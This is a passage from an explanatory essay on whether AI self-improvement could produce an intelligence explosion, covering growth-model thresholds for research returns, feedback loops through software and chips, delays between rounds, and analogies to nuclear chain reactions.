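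These objections leave the proportionality thesis with very little support. It is still useful as a condition that an explosion would have to meet. Replacing "intelligence" with "ability to do AI research" gives a testable version, because people can measure how much faster research goes with a better AI.

In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper, RobertM gave another reason to expect large gains. He argued that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something more intelligent than themselves. Their scientific ability is a by-product of intelligence that evolved for simple tools and social life. Christiano used the same fact against the hominid argument, but here it supports the opposite side, because a process that selected directly for research ability might go well beyond human level. This is a good reason to think that much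 better researchers than humans are possible, but an AI slightly better than people might still find the next improvement too difficult.

### Many small innovations

Hanson predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to a year or less, and he expected high returns for the economy as a whole. But he doubted that a single project could get such returns by itself.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep most of the improvements to itself and, once its costs are low enough, to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He writes that sets of tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but that these bursts usually end soon, and that no more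 than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then gives the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing, years ahead of almost everyone else. But the team did not take over any industry, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Its tools had not even made it radically more productive at improving them. Hanson doubts that a few more key ideas, or even a glimpse of modern software, would have changed this. He argues that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

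This affects how much one project can gain from its own discoveries. Hanson lists conditions under which the best competitor pulls far ahead of the rest, such as quality depending on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, and competitors learning little about one another's work. Farming and industry produced less extreme winners than the origin of life did, and he attributes this mainly to information spreading more easily. If AI progress also comes from thousands of small insights that spread, a project that shuts itself off will miss most of them.

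Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's conditions but added one he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this was a large part of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. In a later post, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, he argued that Engelbart's tools could not improve the human brains that still did the hardest part of the work. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why an AI should have a greater cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools.

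Yudkowsky's answer explains Engelbart's failure well. If tools speed up only a tenth of a team's work, the whole job gets at most about 11% faster, no matter how good the tools become. An AI that does all the research would not face this limit, but it would still need the thousands of small insights. It might find many of them by running in thousands of copies, as long as the copies can discover through their own experiments what Engelbart would have had to learn from users. Insights that come only from use in the outside world would come only as fast as that use allows. They would slow a self-improvement loop that depended on them, as delayed neutrons slow a chain reaction that depends on them.

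### How long the returns would have to last

Thorstad's broader criticism is that high returns would have to last a very long time. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers, for instance, imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, and he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. But he argues that a hypothesis this unusual needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he thinks that falling research productivity, bottlenecks and physical limits make it even less likely.

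Thorstad uses population growth to warn against extrapolation. The world had 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past growth and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The feedback loop behind this growth weakened largely because people who became richer chose to have fewer children. AI growth may not slow for the same reason, since companies that profit from AI might keep reinvesting in it. But a curve fitted to past growth can't show that one of the causes of that growth is about to change.

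The most detailed positive argument that Thorstad examines comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain another unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

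Bostrom bases his curve of falling recalcitrance on the assumption that roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, which he thought roughly matched the historical record. Thorstad replies that chip makers needed eighteen times as much effort to keep up their pace, and that a doubling in hardware is not a doubling in intelligence. Both points are correct, so this evidence cannot support Bostrom's curve. An explosion also doesn't require falling recalcitrance, since the doublings can speed up even while recalcitrance rises, provided that effort rises faster.

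Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research institute Epoch AI, made a similar reply in the discussion under Harris's summary. He cited work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which economic growth keeps accelerating although ideas get harder to find. Their result requires that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that economic output can be converted into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, because stronger growth assumptions can always offset them, but he wanted a strong argument that such assumptions were true. He also said that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, did not see the distinction, since economists generally regard innovation as the main cause of long-term growth.

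They also disagreed about whether accelerating growth is unusual. Sevilla said it had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called this "deeply misleading", because the fastest sustained growth anyone has observed is exponential, and in his view history contains only moves from slower modes of growth to faster ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that such moves sounded very much like acceleration. Growth did accelerate over thousands of years, whether smoothly or in steps. But changes that took centuries or millennia are weak evidence for one that would take months, and world economic growth has not kept accelerating over the past half-century.

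Part of the disagreement comes from how much growth each side has in mind. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the thread, suggested using "singularity" for a world economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26% a year. That is far faster than anything in recent history, but it does not require a machine as far above humans as humans are above mice. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

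Prompt criticality also requires less than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. An AI could sustain its own improvement on quickly reinvested gains until it was ten times as capable, then run out of improvements. The returns would need to stay high enough only over that tenfold range. Thorstad's doubts about growth across many orders of magnitude therefore count less against prompt criticality, but the case for it still requires evidence that the returns are high enough to begin with.

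## How much each round must return: the threshold in growth models

Economists can use a standard model of technological growth to calculate how high the returns must be. When they apply it to AI, they track algorithmic efficiency (A) rather than measuring intelligence directly. A is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability, so it doubles when a new training method reaches that level with half the computation. Progress speeds up by itself if each doubling of A takes less time than the last.

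### Jones's research equation

The model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. The speed of improvement depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on the level of technology already reached, which here is A:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more people work on it at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Economists usually assume λ is below 1, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52%.

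The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff can improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes the same staff 41% longer than the one before.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). For any β above 0, this rate falls as A rises, unless L rises too. It stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, so that A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give the example of doubling the number of researchers. The return is 1 if software efficiency also doubles, and 2 if it quadruples. Thorstad's figures for the chip industry imply a return of about 5, since the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over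 four times.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems can now do all the research that people used to do. In his paper for Forethought, Toby Ord sets the amount of research labour equal to the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by A. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with C × A in Jones's equation gives

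dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

The growth rate is now δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With a fixed number of chips, it rises with A if λ is greater than β, so progress accelerates by itself when λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of A doubles the research effort. To keep the growth rate steady, effort must double β/λ times for each doubling of A. If β/λ is less than 1, effort grows by more than this, and the next doubling of A comes sooner.

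Holding C fixed isolates what software could do without new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count a model's algorithms, its training data and the tools around it as software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* likewise makes research labour proportional to the level of software and holds the computing power for experiments constant.

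Substituting C × A for L assumes that the computation needed to train an AI and the computation needed to run it fall at the same rate. A measures the computation needed for training, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computation needed to run them. Eth and Davidson expect both to improve at roughly the same pace. If the computation needed to run an AI fell more slowly, research effort would rise by less than the model predicts, and the threshold return would be higher than 1.

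### Passing the threshold is not enough for speed

In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives results for illustrative values, assuming the first doubling takes one year. A thousandfold improvement is ten doublings.

| λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold improvement | Infinite A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 13.9 years | never |
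| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |

The last column gives the date of a finite-time singularity, when a quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the first doubling takes 1 year and each later one takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 years. With β = 0.2 instead, they take about four years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use such models usually think something will stop the process earlier, but the curve may fit well until then.

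A return of 1.2 is above the threshold, but it doesn't produce very sudden progress. After a thousandfold improvement, which takes seven and a half years, the next doubling still takes six months. If the possible improvements ran out at that point, progress would never have been more than about twice as fast as at the start, and it would have looked much like steady exponential growth.

In the early stages, an AI that had passed the threshold would also be hard to tell apart from one that had missed it. An eightfold improvement takes 2.8 years with a return of 1.2 and 3.2 years with a return of 0.8. A small change in how long the first doubling takes would hide the difference.

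A return of 1.2 also doesn't fully determine how sharply progress would accelerate. Reducing λ to 0.06 and β to 0.05 keeps the return at 1.2, but each doubling then takes only 0.7% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take about 145 years instead of 15. Even with λ at 1, the highest value that Jones's equation normally allows, a return of 1.2 leads to a singularity only after about nine times the first doubling time.

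These times also depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it took five years, a return of 1.2 would lead to a singularity in about 75 years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, makes the same point about a model of the whole economy, in which output near the threshold "may take many decades" to go to infinity.

However, replacing people with AI might make the first doubling much shorter. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers will be able to run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. If this raises research effort a hundredfold, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, progress immediately becomes about six times as fast. A thousandfold improvement then takes 2.2 years instead of 13.9, although each doubling still takes longer than the last. That is much faster than the case with a return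 of 1.2 and no such jump. Ord notes that ten years of progress in one year would be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape.

The size of such a jump may therefore matter more to the speed of progress in the first few years than whether λ/β is slightly above or below 1. But the jump happens only once, and below the threshold its effect fades as improvements get harder to find. Above the threshold, every improvement speeds up progress further.

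### Why constant k is the borderline case

The reaction in a nuclear pile with constant k above 1 grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. In the growth model, growth is exponential only if λ equals β. Economists call this a knife-edge, because even a slight change in either exponent makes growth slow down or speed up.

An extra neutron doesn't make other neutrons more likely to split uranium, so k stays the same however many there are. But when λ/β exceeds 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate of improvement. A pile could behave like this only if k rose as the neutrons multiplied.

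The two thresholds also differ in what happens below them. A subcritical chain reaction dies out because its neutrons get used up, but a better algorithm isn't used up when an AI runs it. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, which is below the threshold, an AI never stops improving, and A eventually grows roughly as the tenth power of time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe growth below the threshold as "fizzling out", but near the threshold this could take a very long time.

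They call growth above the threshold "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that the growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. They use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. Exponential growth does not meet that definition, so it excludes an atomic bomb, whose neutrons multiply exponentially until the material flies apart. It also excludes an AI whose capabilities doubled every week for a year, although that AI would fit Yudkowsky's description of prompt criticality. The threshold in the growth model requires growth to accelerate, which is a stricter condition than continued fast growth.

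Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any particular date. In Ord's example, some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising in this way, the measure follows

A = e^(0.05t²),

where t is the time in months. By this formula, A grows about 1,300-fold in the first year, but it is finite on every date. Many economic models leave out this possibility because they make the rate of improvement a fixed power of A. With a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity.

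### Efficiency is not the same as intelligence

Ord points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely an explosion of labour. It measures how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and that number can grow without any of them becoming more intelligent. He thinks the model may still give a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do so when that helped more.

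Eth and Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements, which let a new system roughly match older ones using less computation, from capability improvements, which let it do new things or do old ones better. They think capability improvements may have contributed even more to recent progress, but nobody has a good way to measure them. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying its model GPT-3.5 to hold useful conversations, and it is hard to express that improvement as a number of doublings. The two kinds overlap, because a developer can use a more efficient training method to train a larger and more capable model for the same cost.

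This suggests that a model that includes only efficiency understates how much AI could contribute to research. But more efficiency does not guarantee every kind of ability. Much of developers' recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ord doubts that current methods would work well on tasks without such a check, even with unlimited computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones enter the condition for accelerating efficiency. An AI could therefore pass the threshold by getting ever better at speeding up training runs, while its ability to run a company or treat patients improved much more slowly.

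### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the threshold to cases where AI does only part of the research or where AI labour is not proportional to A. For each feedback loop from the level of efficiency to the rate of improvement, they multiply the elasticities along the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Progress in efficiency accelerates by itself if the products for all the loops add up to more than 1.

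Their basic model has two loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find new ones. In Jones's equation this loop has a strength of 1 − β. The second loop goes through AI capabilities, because better algorithms make more capable AI, which then adds to the research effort that improves algorithms. If a 1% rise in A increases research effort by e%, the strength of the second loop is λ × e. The condition is

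(1 − β) + λ × e > 1, or (λ/β) × e > 1.

If AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to A, then e is 1 and the condition becomes λ/β > 1, as before. If people still do some of the work, e will usually be lower. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, an e of 0.5 makes the total 0.8, which is too low. Progress accelerates only when e exceeds 0.83. With β = 0.2, an e above 0.33 is enough, so AI could pass the threshold while people were still doing much of the research.

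The product (λ/β) × e behaves like k below the threshold. Without feedback from AI, a 1% increase in the inputs that AI does not provide, such as human researchers, would eventually raise A by λ/β per cent. With feedback, this rise increases the research effort, which raises A again, and so on. The total effect is the original one divided by 1 minus the product, the same formula as for a stray neutron in a subcritical pile. If the non-AI inputs grow at a steady rate, a product of 0.5 eventually makes efficiency grow twice as fast as it would without AI's help, and a product of 0.9 makes it grow ten times as fast. AI could thus greatly speed up its own development without being able to sustain the acceleration. Someone who knew only that AI had made progress several times as fast could not tell whether the product had passed 1.

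### Why full automation does not settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's certainty that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an explosion. They argue that this does not follow even if the machine can do all the research on its successor. If improvements get harder to find faster than research effort grows, the total stays below 1. This happens with λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 and e = 1, where A grows more and more slowly even though people are no longer involved in the research.

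To pass the threshold with those values, e would have to exceed 1.25, meaning that research effort would have to rise by more than 1.25% for every 1% rise in efficiency. Running more copies on the same chips cannot achieve this by itself, because it raises effort only in proportion to A. Better algorithms would also have to make each copy a better researcher. How much they would improve each copy depends on the return to intelligence in AI research, which the standard model leaves out because it measures only efficiency.

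The model also makes the strong assumption that λ stays constant however many researchers there are. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers always make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find, implement and test improvements in sequence.

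Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited either by the number of researchers or by "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing up work and combining the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the main technology, the explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

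On this view, a return above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs. The objection applies mainly to growth in the number of AI researchers. Trammell allows that AI researchers might also become more intelligent, or more varied in how they think, than any group of people. He expects machines to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results directly. This could produce a large one-time gain when machines first replace people.

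The elasticities can also change in other ways. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute is the sum of what two algorithms use. If both use the same amount initially and AI can improve only one, even an infinite improvement in that one only halves the total. Progress might accelerate for a while, then stall until AI could improve the other algorithm too. They call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

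A total above 1 today therefore does not prove that acceleration will continue. Ord argues more generally that whether a process reaches infinity depends on its entire future course, and that stronger returns later can offset weak ones earlier. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

### Loops that need money and chips

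The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips. In reality, more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse a network of such loops across areas of research and the wider economy. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

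The loops can reinforce one another. When chips and data accumulate alongside efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues divide the strength of the AI research loop by β, giving (λ/β) × e, and then add the strengths of the economic loops. If the research loop contributed 0.7 and the economic loops a total of 0.4, no single loop could sustain an acceleration, but together they could, because their combined strength would be 1.1.

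This explains how a model can predict explosive growth from very little automation. In the model that Davidson and colleagues use, growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector, including research. The effect is small at first and rises steeply near the threshold, as in a subcritical pile, so automating 8% of tasks only doubles the long-run growth rate. The 13% figure depends on a formula in which growth in the automated tasks can always make up for slow growth in the others. The economists themselves think bottlenecks from the slow tasks are important, though they find that automating new tasks fast enough could overcome them.

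An AI whose research loop contributed 0.7 to a total of 1.1 would resemble Chicago Pile-1, which needed delayed neutrons to sustain its chain reaction. The AI's progress would accelerate, but only with chips that someone had to pay for and manufacture. To be prompt critical in the growth model's stricter sense, an AI would need its fast loops alone to total more than 1.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the probability that each of three feedback loops would be enough by itself to sustain accelerating progress: 50% for software, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement. They make software, the only loop that needs no new chips, the least likely of the three to sustain acceleration.

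## How long each round takes: fast loops, slow loops and generation time

The software loop may be the least likely of the three to sustain acceleration, but it is the quickest. In Jones's equation, a better algorithm speeds up research as soon as someone finds it, so the equation leaves out this advantage. In practice a developer may first have to train a new model with the algorithm, and a better chip is no use until a factory has made it.

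### Delays from seconds to decades

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the loops by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and how trained models are used. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their circuits). In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

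| Loop | What has to happen before AI benefits | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Developers train a new model | about 3 months, much less for changes made after training |
| Chip technology | Factories adopt the new technology and print a stock of chips | many months |
| Chip production | Someone builds new factories | years |

Each loop has faster and slower parts. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but ASML must build and install new machines before they can use its advances. Discoveries in basic materials science can take much longer to reach a chip. In his paper for Forethought, Toby Ord gives a range from seconds for improving a scaffold, the program that supplies a model's instructions and tools, to decades for finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the most advanced chips.

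Ord also uses the term "generation time" for these loops. It is the time a gain takes to feed back into the loop, not how often gains occur. If a training run takes three months, a laboratory that starts one every week still waits three months for each result.

The fastest loops may produce little improvement. Ord describes an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same. He expects some gains but thinks the agent is very unlikely to "take off towards infinity", because the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research. Yudkowsky's self-optimising compiler had the same problem.

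### Which gains count as prompt

Software gains correspond roughly to prompt neutrons, and gains from chips to delayed ones. But Yudkowsky's definition doesn't clearly cover a better chip that existing factories can make but that would still take many months to arrive.

Uranium has no such borderline cases, because even the fastest group of delayed neutrons has a half-life about 150 times as long as a prompt generation in Fermi's pile. The delays in AI development range from seconds to decades, with no obvious gap.

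An AI might therefore be prompt critical by one standard but not by another. Suppose each improvement leads to a total of 0.4 further improvements within a week, 0.9 within three months and 1.1 within three years. This AI could sustain its progress if it could wait three years for some of its gains, but not if it relied only on gains that arrive within three months. Anyone who calls an AI prompt critical should say how short a delay they mean.

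### When a fast loop needs a slow one

An invented example with only two delays shows how much this matters. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.1 others of the same size, 0.9 of them through software after three months and 0.2 through chips after three years. If improvements arrive at a rate that grows by a factor of e^g each year, those that arrived three months ago were fewer by a factor of e^(−0.25g), and those from three years ago by a factor of e^(−3g). The growth rate g must therefore satisfy

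0.9 × e^(−0.25g) + 0.2 × e^(−3g) = 1.

The solution is g ≈ 0.14, so the rate of improvement doubles in about 4.9 years. If the entire return of 1.1 came back in three months, the rate would double in about 1.8 years. The total return is the same in both cases, and only the delay on less than a fifth of it differs.

The remaining fifth has such a large effect because the software loop can't continue without it. At a return of 0.9, one improvement starts a chain that averages 10 improvements, including the first, before it dies out. Those 10 then lead to 10 × 0.2 = 2 improvements through chips, and each of these starts another software chain. The prompt chains in Chicago Pile-1 depended on delayed neutrons in the same way.

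Speeding up the software loop doesn't help much in this situation. Even if software gains arrived instantly, the chips would still take three years each round, and the doubling time would fall only from 4.9 years to 3. Cutting the chip delay from three years to eighteen months would reduce the doubling time to 3.3 years, almost as much as making software gains instant.

The table keeps the return from chips at 0.2 after three years and varies the return from software.

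| Return from software | Total return | Doubling time if software takes three months | Doubling time if software takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | no growth | no growth |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 years | 51 days |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 10 months | 27 days |

With three-month rounds, growth speeds up considerably but gradually as the software return passes 1. With weekly rounds, raising the return from 0.9 to 1.1 makes growth more than twenty times as fast. The prompt threshold matters most when the fast loop is much faster than the slow one. In Fermi's pile, the average delayed neutron took some 8,000 times as long as a prompt one, while a three-year slow loop takes only 12 times as long as a three-month fast loop. If most software gains had to wait for a three-month training run, an AI that became prompt critical would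 speed up much less abruptly than a reactor.

The example assumes that every improvement brings the same return. This is the borderline case in the growth model, where growth is exponential. Both the returns and the delays could grow or shrink as the AI improves.

### Using up the quick improvements first

Adding slower loops makes it more likely that progress will accelerate, but the acceleration takes longer. Forethought roughly estimates the chance of acceleration at 50% for software alone, about 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with chip production as well. These figures leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

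The paper describes three scenarios. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration without chip production. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because factories take time to build, but eventually it doubles every few months or faster. In the bumpy scenario, software alone drives rapid progress up to roughly a thousandfold gain, and the slower loops take over later. In the rapid scenario, software brings a gain of a millionfold or more within months. The resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips so much that progress hardly slows when software improvements start to run out.

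In the bumpy scenario, the AI is prompt critical only for a while. Forethought expects developers who want fast progress to start with the improvements that take effect soonest, such as changes to a model after its training, and to turn to improvements with longer delays as these run out. This would lengthen the average generation time even if no kind of improvement became slower. The average would fall only if AI shortened the individual delays faster than developers moved on to slower kinds of work.

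Forethought thinks the delays could shrink, because the fastest parts of each loop will be automated first and will then help to shorten the rest. It also suggests that fruit flies are a natural analogue of very fast chip production, since they can double their numbers, and so their total stock of brains, in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can, and Forethought accepts that general-purpose hardware might take longer to make. Flies show that complex computing machinery can be copied quickly, but nobody knows how to make a factory do so.

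### Retraining and the pace of the software loop

Training is the longest common delay in the software loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of progress but not prevent it.

Better algorithms can also shorten training. Suppose a run takes 100 days and each new model makes the next run 10% faster. The runs then take 100 days, 91 days, 83 days and so on, and even infinitely many of them would take only 1,100 days in total. In reality, runs could not keep getting shorter forever. A developer also has to choose whether to use each gain in efficiency for a shorter run or a larger model.

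*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* simulates how much retraining slows a software explosion. If the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. A simpler theoretical analysis predicts a smaller slowdown because it assumes that training runs have already become very short by the time the explosion begins.

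These figures come from a rough research note, and Forethought says it is less confident than usual in the methods. If they are about right, an intelligence explosion that requires retraining the AI would take most of a year. It could still be prompt critical in Yudkowsky's sense, since it needs no new factories, but it would be far slower than his example of superintelligence within five seconds. An explosion that fast would have to come almost entirely from improvements that an AI can use without retraining.

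### Why larger gains alone never reach infinity

In the growth model, any return to research above 1 sends efficiency to infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous, so delays change it.

Real feedback comes in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone and start the next one. People often can't hear steps that short, so a continuous equation describes the sound well enough. In AI development, a step may take months or years.

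For example, suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one year. But if the AI has to wait a year before it can use its gains, A is only 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. A is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount. This is true however fast the gains grow from one round to the next, as long as the rounds don't keep getting shorter.

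Fixed delays alone are not very reassuring, though. If the same AI could use its gains every month, A would be about 7 after one year and nearly 6 million after eighteen months. A would never reach infinity, but that would hardly matter to people living through those last six months.

To reach infinity by a definite date, the AI must get through infinitely many rounds before then. Ord's theorem says that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

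- the generation times T₁, T₂, T₃, … add up to a finite total;
- the gains in A from the successive rounds add up without limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about doing infinitely many things in a finite time. Rounds that take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … of a year meet it, since they add up to one year. Rounds that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … of a year also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because they shrink so slowly that their total eventually exceeds any number of years.

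Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, A never becomes infinite, even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, A becomes infinite after about 101 years, even if the nth round adds only 1/n. But in the second case, A has grown by only 100 after about 64 years, and by then the AI has gone through about 10⁴³ rounds, more than any physical process could complete. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and a real AI might do far more in a few large steps than in any number of tiny ones.

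For this reason the theorem is more useful for judging models than for judging danger. A model that predicts infinite capability in, say, 2035 depends on the assumption, stated or not, that generation times will shrink towards zero. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely, since each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum amount of time. Once he takes delays into account, he expects that strong returns will normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. The continuous models allow such growth only in a narrow range of cases.

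Ord also warns against using doubling time in place of generation time. A loop that doubles A every second and one that quadruples it every two seconds have the same doubling time. If the generation time stays fixed while the gain per round keeps rising, the doubling time falls towards zero, and A may seem to be approaching infinity when it isn't. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later stage that trains a model on tasks with checkable answers.

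### Solomonoff's halving rounds

The simplest model in which the rounds do shrink fast enough comes from Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) expected the first self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045.

As Ord retells the model, computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the research that makes them faster. The AI researchers run on the new computers, so each doubling also doubles the speed at which they work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that half a year. The total is

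2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Yudkowsky's imaginary chip engineers follow the same pattern, with a first round of 18 months instead of two years. In both cases, every round brings the same proportional gain, and growth accelerates only because the rounds get shorter.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time would stay finite even with much slower improvement. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, … of the first round's time and together last about 1.64 times as long as the first. If it is only n times as fast, they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and their total is infinite.

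Faster chips have become harder to design, but this trend alone would hardly slow Solomonoff's process. In the chip industry's past, each doubling needed about 15% more research effort than the one before. If that continued and nothing else mattered, each round would take about 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the total would rise from 4 years to 4.7.

Manufacturing is a more serious problem. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster can finish a design a thousand times sooner, but the factory still takes as long to make the chip. Solomonoff's model treats the whole two years as thinking time. If three months of it were manufacturing that AI couldn't speed up, no round could take less than three months, however fast the researchers became, and the computers would never reach infinite speed. Ord also mentions the growing cost of chip factories and the physical limits on chips.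 The model works best for the thinking and software parts of AI development, though even there researchers have to wait for training runs, as chip designers wait for the factory.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

In Solomonoff's model, every gain in AI goes straight back into research. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences allows for some gains never reaching research and the rest arriving after a delay. Burtsev measures an AI's research capability, x, by how cheaply it can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 0.01 in x means the tasks cost about 1% less.

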